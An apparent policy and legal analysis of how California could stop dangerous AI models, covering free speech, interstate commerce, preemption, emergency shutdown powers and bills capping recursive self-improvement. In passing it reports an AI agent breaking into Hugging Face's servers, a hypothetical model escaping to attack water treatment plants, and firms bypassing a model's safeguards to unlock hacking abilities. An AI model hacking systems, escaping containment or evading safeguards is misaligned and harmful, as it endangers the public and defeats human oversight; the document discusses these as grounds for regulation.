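In the 1990s the federal government required a licence to export encryption software, and treated posting it online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled two to one that the licensing rules were a prior restraint. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas. It did not decide whether the same was true of the version of a program that only machines can read. The court later withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did.

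In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor sued for the right to post encryption programs on his website. The Sixth Circuit agreed that source code is speech but said judges must also consider what the code does. The California Supreme Court took a similar approach in 2003, in a case about a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It accepted that the program was speech but did not treat an order against posting it as a prior restraint, because the order was meant to protect trade secrets, not to suppress an idea. The court still required such an order to restrict no more speech than necessary. A lower court later threw out the injunction because the program had spread too widely to be a secret.

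Model weights are harder to call speech than source code, because nobody can read billions of numbers and learn an idea from them. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that there is no general constitutional right to distribute model weights. A developer could reply that researchers share weights so that others can check and build on their work, much as cryptographers shared code. If a California judge followed the DVD case, the state could probably defend a narrow order against publishing the weights of a model that had taken over water treatment plants in tests, because the order would be aimed at what the model can do.

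Most customers never receive a model's weights but ask it questions and read its answers, which look much more like speech than the weights do. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that the First Amendment protects much of what AI models write, partly because users have a right to receive information. Judges have not settled the question. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide said she was "not prepared" at that stage to treat a chatbot's words as speech.

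The strength of a free speech challenge would also depend on the kind of danger. If the state blocked a model because it explains how to make a virus more contagious, it would be objecting to the information in the model's answers, and judges usually apply their strictest test to restrictions based on what speech says. Blocking a model because its agents break into computers would target conduct instead. Free speech law may therefore protect a model that teaches people to make biological weapons more than one that hacks by itself, although the first could kill far more people. The state would have a strong interest in preventing those deaths, but it would have to show that no narrower step, such as a filter on biology questions, would work.

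Using a model internally is mostly conduct rather than speech. OpenAI could hardly argue that its agent was expressing an opinion when it broke into Hugging Face's servers. Whether training counts as speech is less clear. A developer could compare it to writing a book, since a ban on writing suppresses speech as effectively as a ban on publishing. The state could answer that it was restricting the building of a dangerous tool, and that the developer could still publish its research. No appeals court seems to have ruled on either argument.

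The Supreme Court's January 2025 decision on TikTok gives the state some support. The justices unanimously upheld a federal law that would shut the app down in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. They assumed the law restricted speech, but used a fairly lenient test because Congress was mainly worried about China collecting Americans' data. California could likewise argue that it was worried about attacks, not opinions. But the justices also deferred to Congress on national security, and they would probably defer less to a state.

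A broad statute would be harder for developers to overturn as a whole. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that a law restricting some speech is invalid in its entirety only if its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. A statute that also covered internal use and hacking agents would have many applications that barely involve speech. Developers might do better to wait and challenge a particular order.

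### When the judge helps, and when surprise hurts

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a state board that had to approve every film before a cinema could show it. The justices said that the censor in such a system must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected, and that any ban before the judge rules must be brief. The panel in Bernstein's case faulted the encryption rules for lacking such safeguards.

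Anthropic's proposal includes the first safeguard, because the attorney general must sue to block a model. Lawmakers could add the others by putting the burden of proof on the state and setting a short deadline for the judge's decision. These steps would address the complaint that officials could delay a release for months without explaining why, but not the problem posed by *Near* and the Pentagon Papers case, in which the government had gone to court and the evidence was still not good enough.

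Free speech law also limits emergency orders. In 1968 the Supreme Court overturned a ten-day restraining order against a white supremacist group's rallies in Maryland because officials had obtained it without trying to notify the group. The state would most want to act without notice when a developer was about to publish a model's weights, but that is also when an order is most likely to count as a restraint on speech. To get an order without notice, the attorney general would need specific evidence that the company would respond to a warning by publishing sooner, such as an engineer's message saying so.

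### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The first major free speech ruling on a California AI developer law concerns disclosure requirements rather than limits on releasing models. AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data covering twelve topics, including where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. xAI sued at the end of 2025. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the company argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, violated its freedom of speech and was unconstitutionally vague.

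On 4 March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued, writing that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). But he also warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" of its free speech claim, a point Sokhansanj and Arnold stress in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026).

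That warning reflects the test he chose. When a state makes a company speak, judges use one of three tests:

- Under strict scrutiny, the law must be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Few laws survive.
- Under the intermediate test for commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- Under the most lenient test, the state can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not too burdensome. Most laws survive.

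Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare products. He chose the intermediate test over the lenient one California preferred, noting that the Supreme Court has used the lenient test mainly for misleading advertisements. He thought it was too early to decide whether the law demanded more than necessary.

xAI appealed. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) summarises its opening brief, in which the company said that California had defended the law only by pointing to "consumer curiosity", and that Bernal himself had found this interest insufficient. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech group at Columbia University, took California's side in July. In its brief, Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argued that large companies control what the public can learn about AI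 systems and that transparency laws can break that control. xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November to reverse the ruling, and the judges had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

*The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, from Transformer, probably overstates the danger in its title, since the judges could rule narrowly on training data. But a broad ruling for xAI would threaten the risk reports that Anthropic wants every six months. A summary of training data is mostly factual, while these reports would require a developer to judge how dangerous its own models are, and Ninth Circuit judges have been sceptical of duties like that. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe how the court blocked a California law that made online services report the risks their products pose to children,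 partly because it required companies "to opine on" harmful content. Keeping Anthropic's proposed reports confidential might not help, because the reports in that case would have gone only to the state.

Courts could still block a model without the developer's reports, because an embedded auditor can test the model and describe the results without making the developer say anything. Lawmakers worried about the appeal could therefore rely more on auditors and limit the company's reports to facts, such as test scores and safeguards.

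### Could California control a release in other states?

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states. Judges infer from this that states can't discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this rule the dormant commerce clause. A developer could argue that if California blocked a model, it would be deciding what people in the other 49 states can use.

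The leading case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from farms, including those in other states, that keep breeding pigs in very small pens. Nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from elsewhere, so farmers in Iowa had to rebuild their barns or give up a large market. The Supreme Court upheld the law. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote, "Policy choices like these usually belong to the people and their elected representatives." All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is invalid just because it has large practical effects in other states.

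Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, applies *Ross* to state AI laws and concludes that the main ones would probably survive. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued that such laws burden trade more than they improve safety. It relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Supreme Court overturned an Arizona order requiring a grower to pack his cantaloupes in the state. Under *Pike*, even a law that treats everyone equally is invalid if its burden on trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Bullock replies that the justices in *Pike* expressly distinguished safety laws, and that legislators should decide whether a safety law works.

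Bullock was writing mostly about transparency laws, and a ban on a model would be a much heavier burden. Four justices in *Ross* would have let the pork producers try to prove that their burden was excessive, so a developer could still argue this. The state would have a good answer if an auditor had found that the model could poison a town's water. The judge's involvement helps because the state would have evidence about one model's dangers instead of a general prediction about AI. California could also easily show that it was not favouring local companies, since several of the largest developers have their headquarters there.

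A narrower order might forbid only sales to Californians, as the pork law does. If the model ran on the developer's servers, the developer could refuse customers with California billing addresses and block connections from the state. Some people would get around the block, but most businesses would not. The developer could then release the model everywhere except California without violating the order.

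An order that blocked a model's release only in California would be easy to defend in court but would do almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Someone in Nevada could use the model to attack a water plant in Fresno. If the developer published the weights elsewhere, a Californian could obtain a copy within minutes. The attorney general would therefore want an order against release anywhere.

*Ross* doesn't clearly allow that. The pork law applied only to meat sold in California, and Gorsuch left room for challenges to laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit struck down part of a California law that required art sellers living in the state to pay artists a royalty even when the sale took place in New York, because the seller's residence was not a strong enough connection. A San Francisco headquarters might not be enough either,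 although a developer whose engineers train, test and launch a model from San Francisco does far more in the state than the art sellers did.

SpaceX, which now owns xAI, would have a better argument against such an order than Anthropic or OpenAI, because it has its headquarters in Texas and trains models in Tennessee. California could probably bar it from offering a dangerous model to Californians, but a judge might refuse to ban the model's release in Texas. Lawmakers should tie each order to work done in California or to harm that could reach the state, and tell judges to keep the narrower part of an order if a higher court strikes down the rest.

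### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. In the text, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he complained of "50 different regulatory regimes" and told federal officials to do several things:

- The US attorney general would set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws.
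- The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
- Officials would withhold some broadband funding from states on the list, and would consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when federal consumer protection law overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.
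- White House advisers would draft a bill for Congress to override state laws.

None of this cancels a state law, because an executive order only instructs federal officials. Bullock writes that Trump's order "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws". Congress can override state law by statute, and a federal agency can sometimes do so by regulation, if Congress has authorized it. The task force can only ask a judge to find that a state law already violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal rule.

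The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026, but its first big intervention was against Colorado. On 24 April, it joined xAI's lawsuit over the state's law on discrimination by AI systems. Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote that "AI models should not be required to alter truthful output to comply with DEI," in a post quoted in Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), the department did not mention the task force in its press statement, and it did not mention effects on other states in its complaint. The Commerce Department had still not published its list, which was due on 11 March.

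Colorado's governor signed a milder replacement on 14 May, before a judge had ruled on either challenge. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The federal government therefore got much of what it wanted without having to prove its legal theory. California's leaders are less likely to back down, but Colorado's experience could deter smaller states from copying a California law.

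The federal arguments against Colorado's law would be hard to use against a California order blocking a model. A judge who pauses a model doesn't tell the developer to change its answers, so Sacks's complaint about truthful output would not apply. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that the FTC's commissioners voted 2 to 0 in July to seek comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if it did, federal rules against deceiving customers would not obviously conflict with an order to stop a model from attacking computers.

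The task force might have more success against the rest of Anthropic's proposal. Trump told the Commerce Department to look for laws that compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, which is essentially xAI's argument. A leaked draft of the executive order criticised SB 53 by name, but the final version didn't. Bullock still thought the administration would probably target the law, and Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* listed it among those at risk. The state could lose the public risk reports even if it kept the power to seek a court order.

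The funding threat is real but weaker against California than against most states. The broadband programme is worth $42.45 billion nationally, and Bullock reports an estimate that more than $21 billion of it will be the kind of funding Trump told officials to withhold. He quotes two commentators who say wealthy states like California and New York "can afford to take a pass" on the money. Agencies could also demand that a state promise not to enforce its AI laws while it receives other grants, but the state could challenge such demands in court.

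### Has Congress acted?

Congress has repeatedly declined to override state AI laws. In mid-2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). Later that year lawmakers left a similar ban out of the annual defence bill, as Manatt's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) reported. In March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and by late November Congress had not passed one.

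A future federal law could block such orders or allow them, depending on its wording. Some proposals would bar states from regulating how companies develop AI models, and the federal bill that Anthropic circulated would have barred states from suspending models over catastrophic risk. Other proposals would let stricter state laws stand. If Congress chose the first approach, federal law would preempt the orders even if a state judge approved each one.

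Until then, a developer might argue that California can't block a model that federal officials have tested without objecting. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). A musician had lost her arm after being injected with a nausea drug, and the manufacturer said federal approval of its warning label protected it from her lawsuit. The justices treated federal approval as a minimum that states could exceed. A voluntary federal test of an AI model would be an even weaker basis for overriding state law, since the developer didn't need permission.

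An order would be harder for California to defend if a federal agency were using the model. States can't regulate the federal government's operations, and that protection can extend to its contractors. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law against private immigration detention centres, reasoning that it would give the state a "virtual power of review" over federal detention decisions. If California's attorney general tried to shut down a model that the Pentagon relied on, the Justice Department would probably make the same argument. Lawmakers could exempt federal use and still let courts block the model for everyone else, if the developer could separate the two.

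### Notice, vague thresholds and compensation

A state can't take away a company's property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a chance to be heard. Anthropic's proposal easily meets that standard, because a judge would hear the company before issuing any order meant to last. The Constitution often requires less in an emergency. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that Chicago didn't need to hold a hearing before seizing and destroying food it believed was rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards.

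"Serious risk" would be easier to attack as vague. A law is unconstitutionally vague if people can't tell what it forbids, or if it leaves officials free to enforce it however they like. In the hypothetical water treatment case, the developer could fairly ask whether 3 successful attacks in the auditor's tests, instead of 9, would also have been too many.

The company would know from a judge's order exactly which model it had to stop using and what it could still do. If lawmakers attached no penalty to the period before the order, the company would have fair notice, because it would face punishment only for disobeying. Courts also tolerate more vagueness in rules for businesses than in criminal laws. But an attorney general could still pursue one developer over a risk and ignore the same risk at another. Lawmakers could reduce that danger with a numerical threshold like SB 53's and a duty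 to explain in writing why a case meets it.

A blocked developer might also demand payment for its losses. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property for public use, and a severe enough regulation can count as a taking. But states have rarely had to pay for stopping something dangerous, and in 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A developer would have a much stronger case for compensation if it were ordered to delete the weights than if it had to pause for a few months but could keep its model and sell others, which would be a weak case.

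The auditors could create a greater risk of trade-secret claims than the court orders. Trade secrets are property, and in 1984 the Supreme Court held that the federal government could owe compensation for revealing a pesticide maker's data after promising to keep it confidential. xAI made a related argument against AB 2013 but did not persuade Bernal at the first stage. Lawmakers could avoid most of this risk by keeping auditors' technical findings sealed.

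A developer might also object to having auditors on its premises. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. Chief Justice John Roberts made an exception for health and safety inspections that the government requires in return for a permit or some other benefit. California does not license frontier models, so lawmakers relying on that exception would first have to create such a benefit. They could instead let auditors work remotely over a secure connection, but the developer would then have more control over what the auditors saw.

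## What did California's own report recommend, and who will act on it?

On 18 November California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report containing the recommendations Newsom had ordered in September. Anthropic wanted a judge to decide whether to block a dangerous model, but the agency recommended letting the state itself order a shutdown in an emergency. Senators introduced the first related bills when the Legislature returned on 7 December, but press accounts of those bills do not describe such a power.

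### Standards, auditors and incident reports

Large developers now write their own safety frameworks under SB 53. The agency wants the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, according to the Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Johnson reported that the baseline standards would cover safety, security and transparency and refer to national and international standards.

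State standards would give evaluators something official to measure a model against, and they would give the attorney general a specific rule to enforce.

It is less clear which companies would have to follow the standards. Newsom's office refers to "all AI companies". But *What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026), a collection of supportive statements, includes praise from the auditing nonprofit AVERI for a recommendation to treat any company that invests heavily in AI research as a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue. That would cover a lab that had raised several billion dollars but had nothing to sell, which SB 53 does not treat as large. The change would hardly matter if every rule applied to every company, so the agency probably intends the heaviest duties for large developers.

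Independent verification organisations would need a licence from the state, which could revoke it if they lacked expertise or were not independent enough of the companies they tested. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI labs so that the labs would keep working with them. The agency suggested that lawmakers consider having state officials assign evaluations to auditors, which would relieve much of that pressure.

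The agency also proposed a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to fund CalCompute, a planned public cloud computing service. The surcharge would add more to the cost of a thorough audit than a cursory one, so lawmakers would need to say how much testing is enough.

Companies would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and report more kinds of incident. The wider definition probably matters more, because SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, so a shorter deadline alone would have changed nothing in July. With both changes, OpenAI might have had to tell the state within two days of learning that its agent was responsible. The agency also wants to extend SB 53's whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, who may find it easier to speak than employees who depend on the company for a salary.

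### A cap held in reserve

The agency recommended that the state be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, although Newsom had not asked about it. The state could impose a cap once automated AI research created a material risk of catastrophe, but the agency wrote, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." AI Special Session quotes that sentence and disagrees with it.

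Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to Johnson. This would help officials see the danger coming, but lawmakers would first have to define what counts as automation. The term could cover anything from an engineer asking a model to fix one line of training code to a company letting a thousand agents design and run experiments overnight.

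### Who could order a shutdown, and when?

Under the agency's plan for emergencies, companies would first have to develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their own models and, Johnson reports, demonstrate that they can do it. If a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, state officials could order an immediate shutdown. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, also mentions a state power to "require corrective action", which might mean something milder, such as making a company disconnect a model from the internet.

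Neither Newsom's office nor Johnson names the official who would issue the order, defines an emergency or mentions a judge. The Office of Emergency Services is an obvious candidate to issue the order, because it already receives incident reports under SB 53. The word "immediate" strongly suggests that a company would have to obey first and could go to court afterwards.

California already has a general procedure that lawmakers could use for this. Under the state's Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that has adopted the procedure can issue a temporary order when there is an immediate danger to public health, safety or welfare. The agency must hear the company first if practicable, and must begin a fuller proceeding within ten days. The company can ask a court to review the order as soon as the agency issues it. Lawmakers could also write a special procedure for AI, with a deadline for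 the judge.

In the hypothetical case of the water treatment plants, the company refused on Monday to stop using its model internally. The auditor told the state on Tuesday, and an official with emergency powers could have ordered a shutdown that day. Under Anthropic's proposal, the attorney general did not go to court until Friday. But the official would still have had to decide whether there was an emergency, since the company said it had closed the gap its agent had escaped through.

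The state's shutdown power might work faster than Anthropic's proposal but cover fewer cases. Suppose an evaluator finds that an unreleased model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The model has not gone awry, and the developer has nothing to contain yet. If lawmakers followed Johnson's description closely, officials might be unable to order a shutdown, but a judge could block the release under Anthropic's proposal. The baseline standards could fill this gap if they prohibited such a release and the state could enforce them in time.

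### How the recommendations compare with Anthropic's letter

Anthropic and the agency agree most closely about auditors and disagree most about who should be able to stop a model. Stanciuc reported that Anthropic told Newsom outside auditors should work inside the leading companies, and Woodside lists "mandatory embedded evaluators" among the agency's recommendations.

| Subject | Anthropic's letter, as reported | November report, as reported | Comparison |
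|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | A judge, at the attorney general's request | State officials, in an emergency | Different |
| When they can do it | After a review finds a "serious risk", or when catastrophic harm is near | When a company refuses to contain a system that has gone awry | Different |
| Auditors inside companies | Yes | Yes | Similar |
| Who pays the auditors | Companies, through a state-run fund | The Legislature would decide | Left open |
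| Ability to shut down models | Yes, with a preference for narrower steps | Yes, with proof that it works | Mostly similar |
| Regular disclosure | Public risk reports at least every six months | Computing power used to automate AI development | Different |
| Safety standards | Not mentioned | Set by the state | Only in the November report |
| Deadline for incident reports | Not mentioned | 48 hours | Only in the November report |
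| AI that designs its successors | A judge could stop further work on a risky model | The state could cap this kind of work | Different |

The similarities don't show that Anthropic influenced the agency, because Newsom had asked about both auditors and kill switches before Anthropic wrote to him. Anthropic's main addition to Newsom's list was the request to a court. Published accounts of the November report do not mention that idea, so it is unclear whether the agency considered it.

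Anthropic may not welcome all the additions. The new deadline for incident reports would be shorter than the 72 hours Anthropic opposed in 2024, when it also objected to prescriptive rules. It may have changed its mind on both points, as it did about blocking models.

It is still undecided who will pay the auditors. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, the legal think tank, noted that the agency expressly left that decision to the Legislature, along with the decision about who selects them. The surcharge would work with either direct payment or a version of Anthropic's fund, as long as someone still charged a fee for each evaluation.

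### Supporters and critics

Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer and a former justice of the California Supreme Court, told Johnson that the company was encouraged to see the report advance the conversation on issues such as independent evaluation, where the report resembles Anthropic's letter. His comment expressed polite support for auditors but did not endorse letting officials shut down a model without going to a judge.

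Safety groups were much more enthusiastic. Jay Shooster, director of the advocacy group Citizen Safe AI, thought Newsom could become "one of the most important people in history" if he got the recommendations into law. Andrew Freedman called the report a "detailed roadmap" for independent oversight, though he expected disagreements over logistics, timing and cost. AVERI wanted auditors' first priority to be monitoring recursive self-improvement.

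Newsom's office chose these statements, so they are weak evidence of how widely people support the plan. Some supporters also have a stake in it. AVERI, for example, exists to promote outside audits of frontier models, which the agency wants to require.

Bullock's praise is more informative because it is specific and he had criticised the auditors in Anthropic's federal draft a month earlier. He had expected the section on kill switches to be "kind of silly" but was pleasantly surprised by the advice on how emergency shutdown powers should work. He thought the recommendations on incident reports were close to what he would have proposed, but said a lot would depend on the law's wording. He also joked that the agency was "BANNING RECURSIVE SELF-IMPROVEMENT" on page six, though it recommends only a power to impose a cap later.

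AI Special Session objects to that delay. The group supports the rest of the report but wants lawmakers to impose a cap now, because by the time the danger is clear "it may be too late". This is a fair worry about a technology that helps speed up its own development. But an immediate cap would require the state to pick a number before collecting any of the disclosures the agency recommends.

Objections from industry are harder to find. The San Francisco Focal's *Newsom to Fast-Track AI Safety Rules as California Transition Looms* (2026) says industry groups are concerned about the cost of compliance and the pace of regulation, but doesn't name the groups. Companies may be waiting for the text of the bills, where they can win exemptions.

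### Newsom's last month and Becerra's first

Newsom presented the recommendations in Washington and called on Congress and President Trump to adopt them, or at least treat them as a minimum, Newsroom America reported. In California he has mostly passed the work to his successor. On 1 December he said lawmakers might pass the bills in a special session he called, but "more likely a special session that Governor Becerra calls". He spoke of the urgency but said he was "in a process of this transition".

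Becerra takes office on 4 January, and his position has become firmer since the summer. In September, CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported that neither he nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, had committed to firm policies on AI safety, including two of the requirements Newsom had called for the same day. After winning the election, Becerra called the November report "a starting point that I will build on".

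Becerra promised to move quickly with the Legislature on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". His list leaves out the cap on recursive self-improvement, although he said he would "calibrate further" where the evidence required it. "Shutdown authority" could mean an order from an official or from a judge, so he could still choose Anthropic's approach without breaking his promise.

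The San Francisco Focal reports that people expect Becerra to call a special session, but his published statement does not mention one. A special session could allow a law to take effect sooner. A law passed in a special session normally takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends, so if Becerra called one in January and lawmakers finished by the end of March, the law would apply from around the end of June. A law passed in the regular session in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, unless two thirds of each house voted to make it urgent.

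AVERI urged Newsom to call a special session or use "existing authorities" in the meantime, but did not say which ones. A governor can proclaim a state of emergency, and California law lists cyberterrorism among the conditions that can justify one. A proclamation might help during an attack by AI agents, but it would be a poor substitute for a statute, because a developer would immediately dispute whether the governor could use emergency powers to shut down a private company's model. The executive order that Newsom planned for December would not create that power either.

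### The bills of 7 December

KQED reported that Newsom did not name the four lawmakers who had drafted bills. Two senators introduced bills on the first day of the session, and both focused on AI that improves itself.

Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat from Menlo Park, introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. He seems to have started before the agency finished its report, since KQED links to a 20 October press release about his legislation. His office says in *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* that the bill is meant to ensure that safety "keeps pace with innovation". Its sponsors, the outside parties that formally back a bill in California, are Attorney General Bonta, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

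As The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes it, the bill would do four main things:

- make leading developers publish monthly reports on how much computing power they devote to safety and how much to advancing capabilities;
- have independent evaluators verify those reports;
- cap the share of computing power that a company can use for recursive self-improvement;
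- make a company wait before using a new model internally to train others.

The Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the waiting period every three months. These reviews are important because the cap is a percentage of a company's chips. A 20% cap would let a company with 100,000 chips use 20,000 of them for self-improvement, and 40,000 if it doubled its chips the following year. The office could lower the percentage as companies add chips, but it mostly deals with wildfires, earthquakes and floods, and would need to hire people who understand how companies train AI models.

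A day later, The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) reported that the office would intervene only after a finding that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. The office could then limit research, make companies use part of their computing power to reduce risks, or delay the internal use of a new model. This differs somewhat from the earlier account, but the two are compatible if the bill contains both permanent limits and stronger measures for dangerous periods.

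Anthropic wanted a judge to be able to delay internal use, while Becker's bill would apparently give that power to an agency. Bonta supports the bill, even though his own office would have brought the cases under Anthropic's proposal. He said he backed it partly because of the problems behind his lawsuit against OpenAI, and that he was "not holding my breath" for Congress to act.

Becker said his bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs, but he did not name them. This would spare startups, but it could also reward the sixth-fastest lab, which could use as much computing power as it liked to catch up until the state added it to the list. He also said the cost of independent evaluation was still being worked out.

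Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, introduced a bill to temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement. That goes further than the agency, which advised against even an immediate cap. Another of his measures would require continuous oversight by the outside evaluators that SB 813 made possible. Using them is now voluntary. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package, apparently McNerney's, that would also create safety standards and "ensure emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI".

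Press accounts of the bills do not explain who could make a company use the shutdown plan it prepares. But other bills may follow, since Newsom spoke of four lawmakers. Lawmakers can usually introduce new bills until late February, and can add a shutdown power to an existing bill after that.

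## Should a judge or an agency decide first?

Anthropic's proposal would require the state to persuade a judge before stopping a model, while California's Government Operations Agency would let officials act on their own in an emergency. Lawmakers could also require government approval before companies release a powerful model. The three designs differ mainly in what happens to the model while the dispute is unresolved.

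| | A court approves first | An agency acts first | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | The state, by suing | The company, by appealing | The developer, by applying |
| The model in the meantime | In use, unless a judge grants an emergency order | Off | Unreleased |
| Who bears the cost of delay | The public | The company and its customers | The developer and its future customers |
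| Likelier mistake | A dangerous model gets through | Officials stop a safe model | Officials hold back a safe model |

Drug regulation shows why officials who approve products tend to be cautious. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to clear the sedative thalidomide without better safety data. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries, and Kelsey became a national hero. Delaying a useful drug also harms patients, but they rarely know it, so reviewers face less pressure to hurry.

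The choice also depends on how often evaluators raise false alarms. Suppose they report 20 models in a year, 4 of which are dangerous, and a judge needs five days to tell which. If an agency stops all 20 first, 16 safe models are unavailable for five days each, or 80 days in total. If the models stay in use until the judge rules, 4 dangerous ones run for five days each, or 20 days in total. Stopping first is better only if a day with a dangerous model in use does more than four times as much harm as a day without a safe one.

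A developer that earns $50 million a month from a model loses about $1.7 million for each day the model is blocked, so letting officials act first breaks even at about $6.7 million of expected harm a day. At the values used earlier, a 1% chance over a month of an attack that kills 10,000 people comes to about $43 million a day, while a 1% chance of a $10 billion cyberattack comes to $3.3 million. On these figures, officials should be able to act first against threats of mass death but not against most other dangers.

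### The June order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June is the clearest example of an agency acting first against an AI model. Congress had not given the department specific power to stop dangerous models, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export law. He sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports.

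The letter relied on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence if a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

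Both powers were poorly suited to this use. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also treated letting a foreigner use the model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still pending in Congress. A rule about specific countries' intelligence services was also a strange basis for restricting every foreigner, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

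The department acted quickly. Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June, and the letter arrived that Friday. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a source close to the company who said officials had first phoned to ask it to take down Fable 5 within 90 minutes, without giving details. In the letter, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

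The two sides still disagree about whether Fable 5 was dangerous. Administration officials told FOX Business that Amazon and five other companies had bypassed its safeguards and unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more powerful model, and that Anthropic had been reckless in its response. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon's researchers had got the model to find some software flaws and show how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same problem to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration. If that is right, taking Fable 5 offline protected almost nobody. But these were Anthropic's own tests, and no judge heard evidence from either side.

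The restrictions lasted 18 days. Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interferes with harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June Lutnick let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments in exchange. Anthropic's own list includes early government access to new models and computing power for government research. Anthropic describes some of these as existing work, but it was in a weak position to refuse while its best products were switched off.

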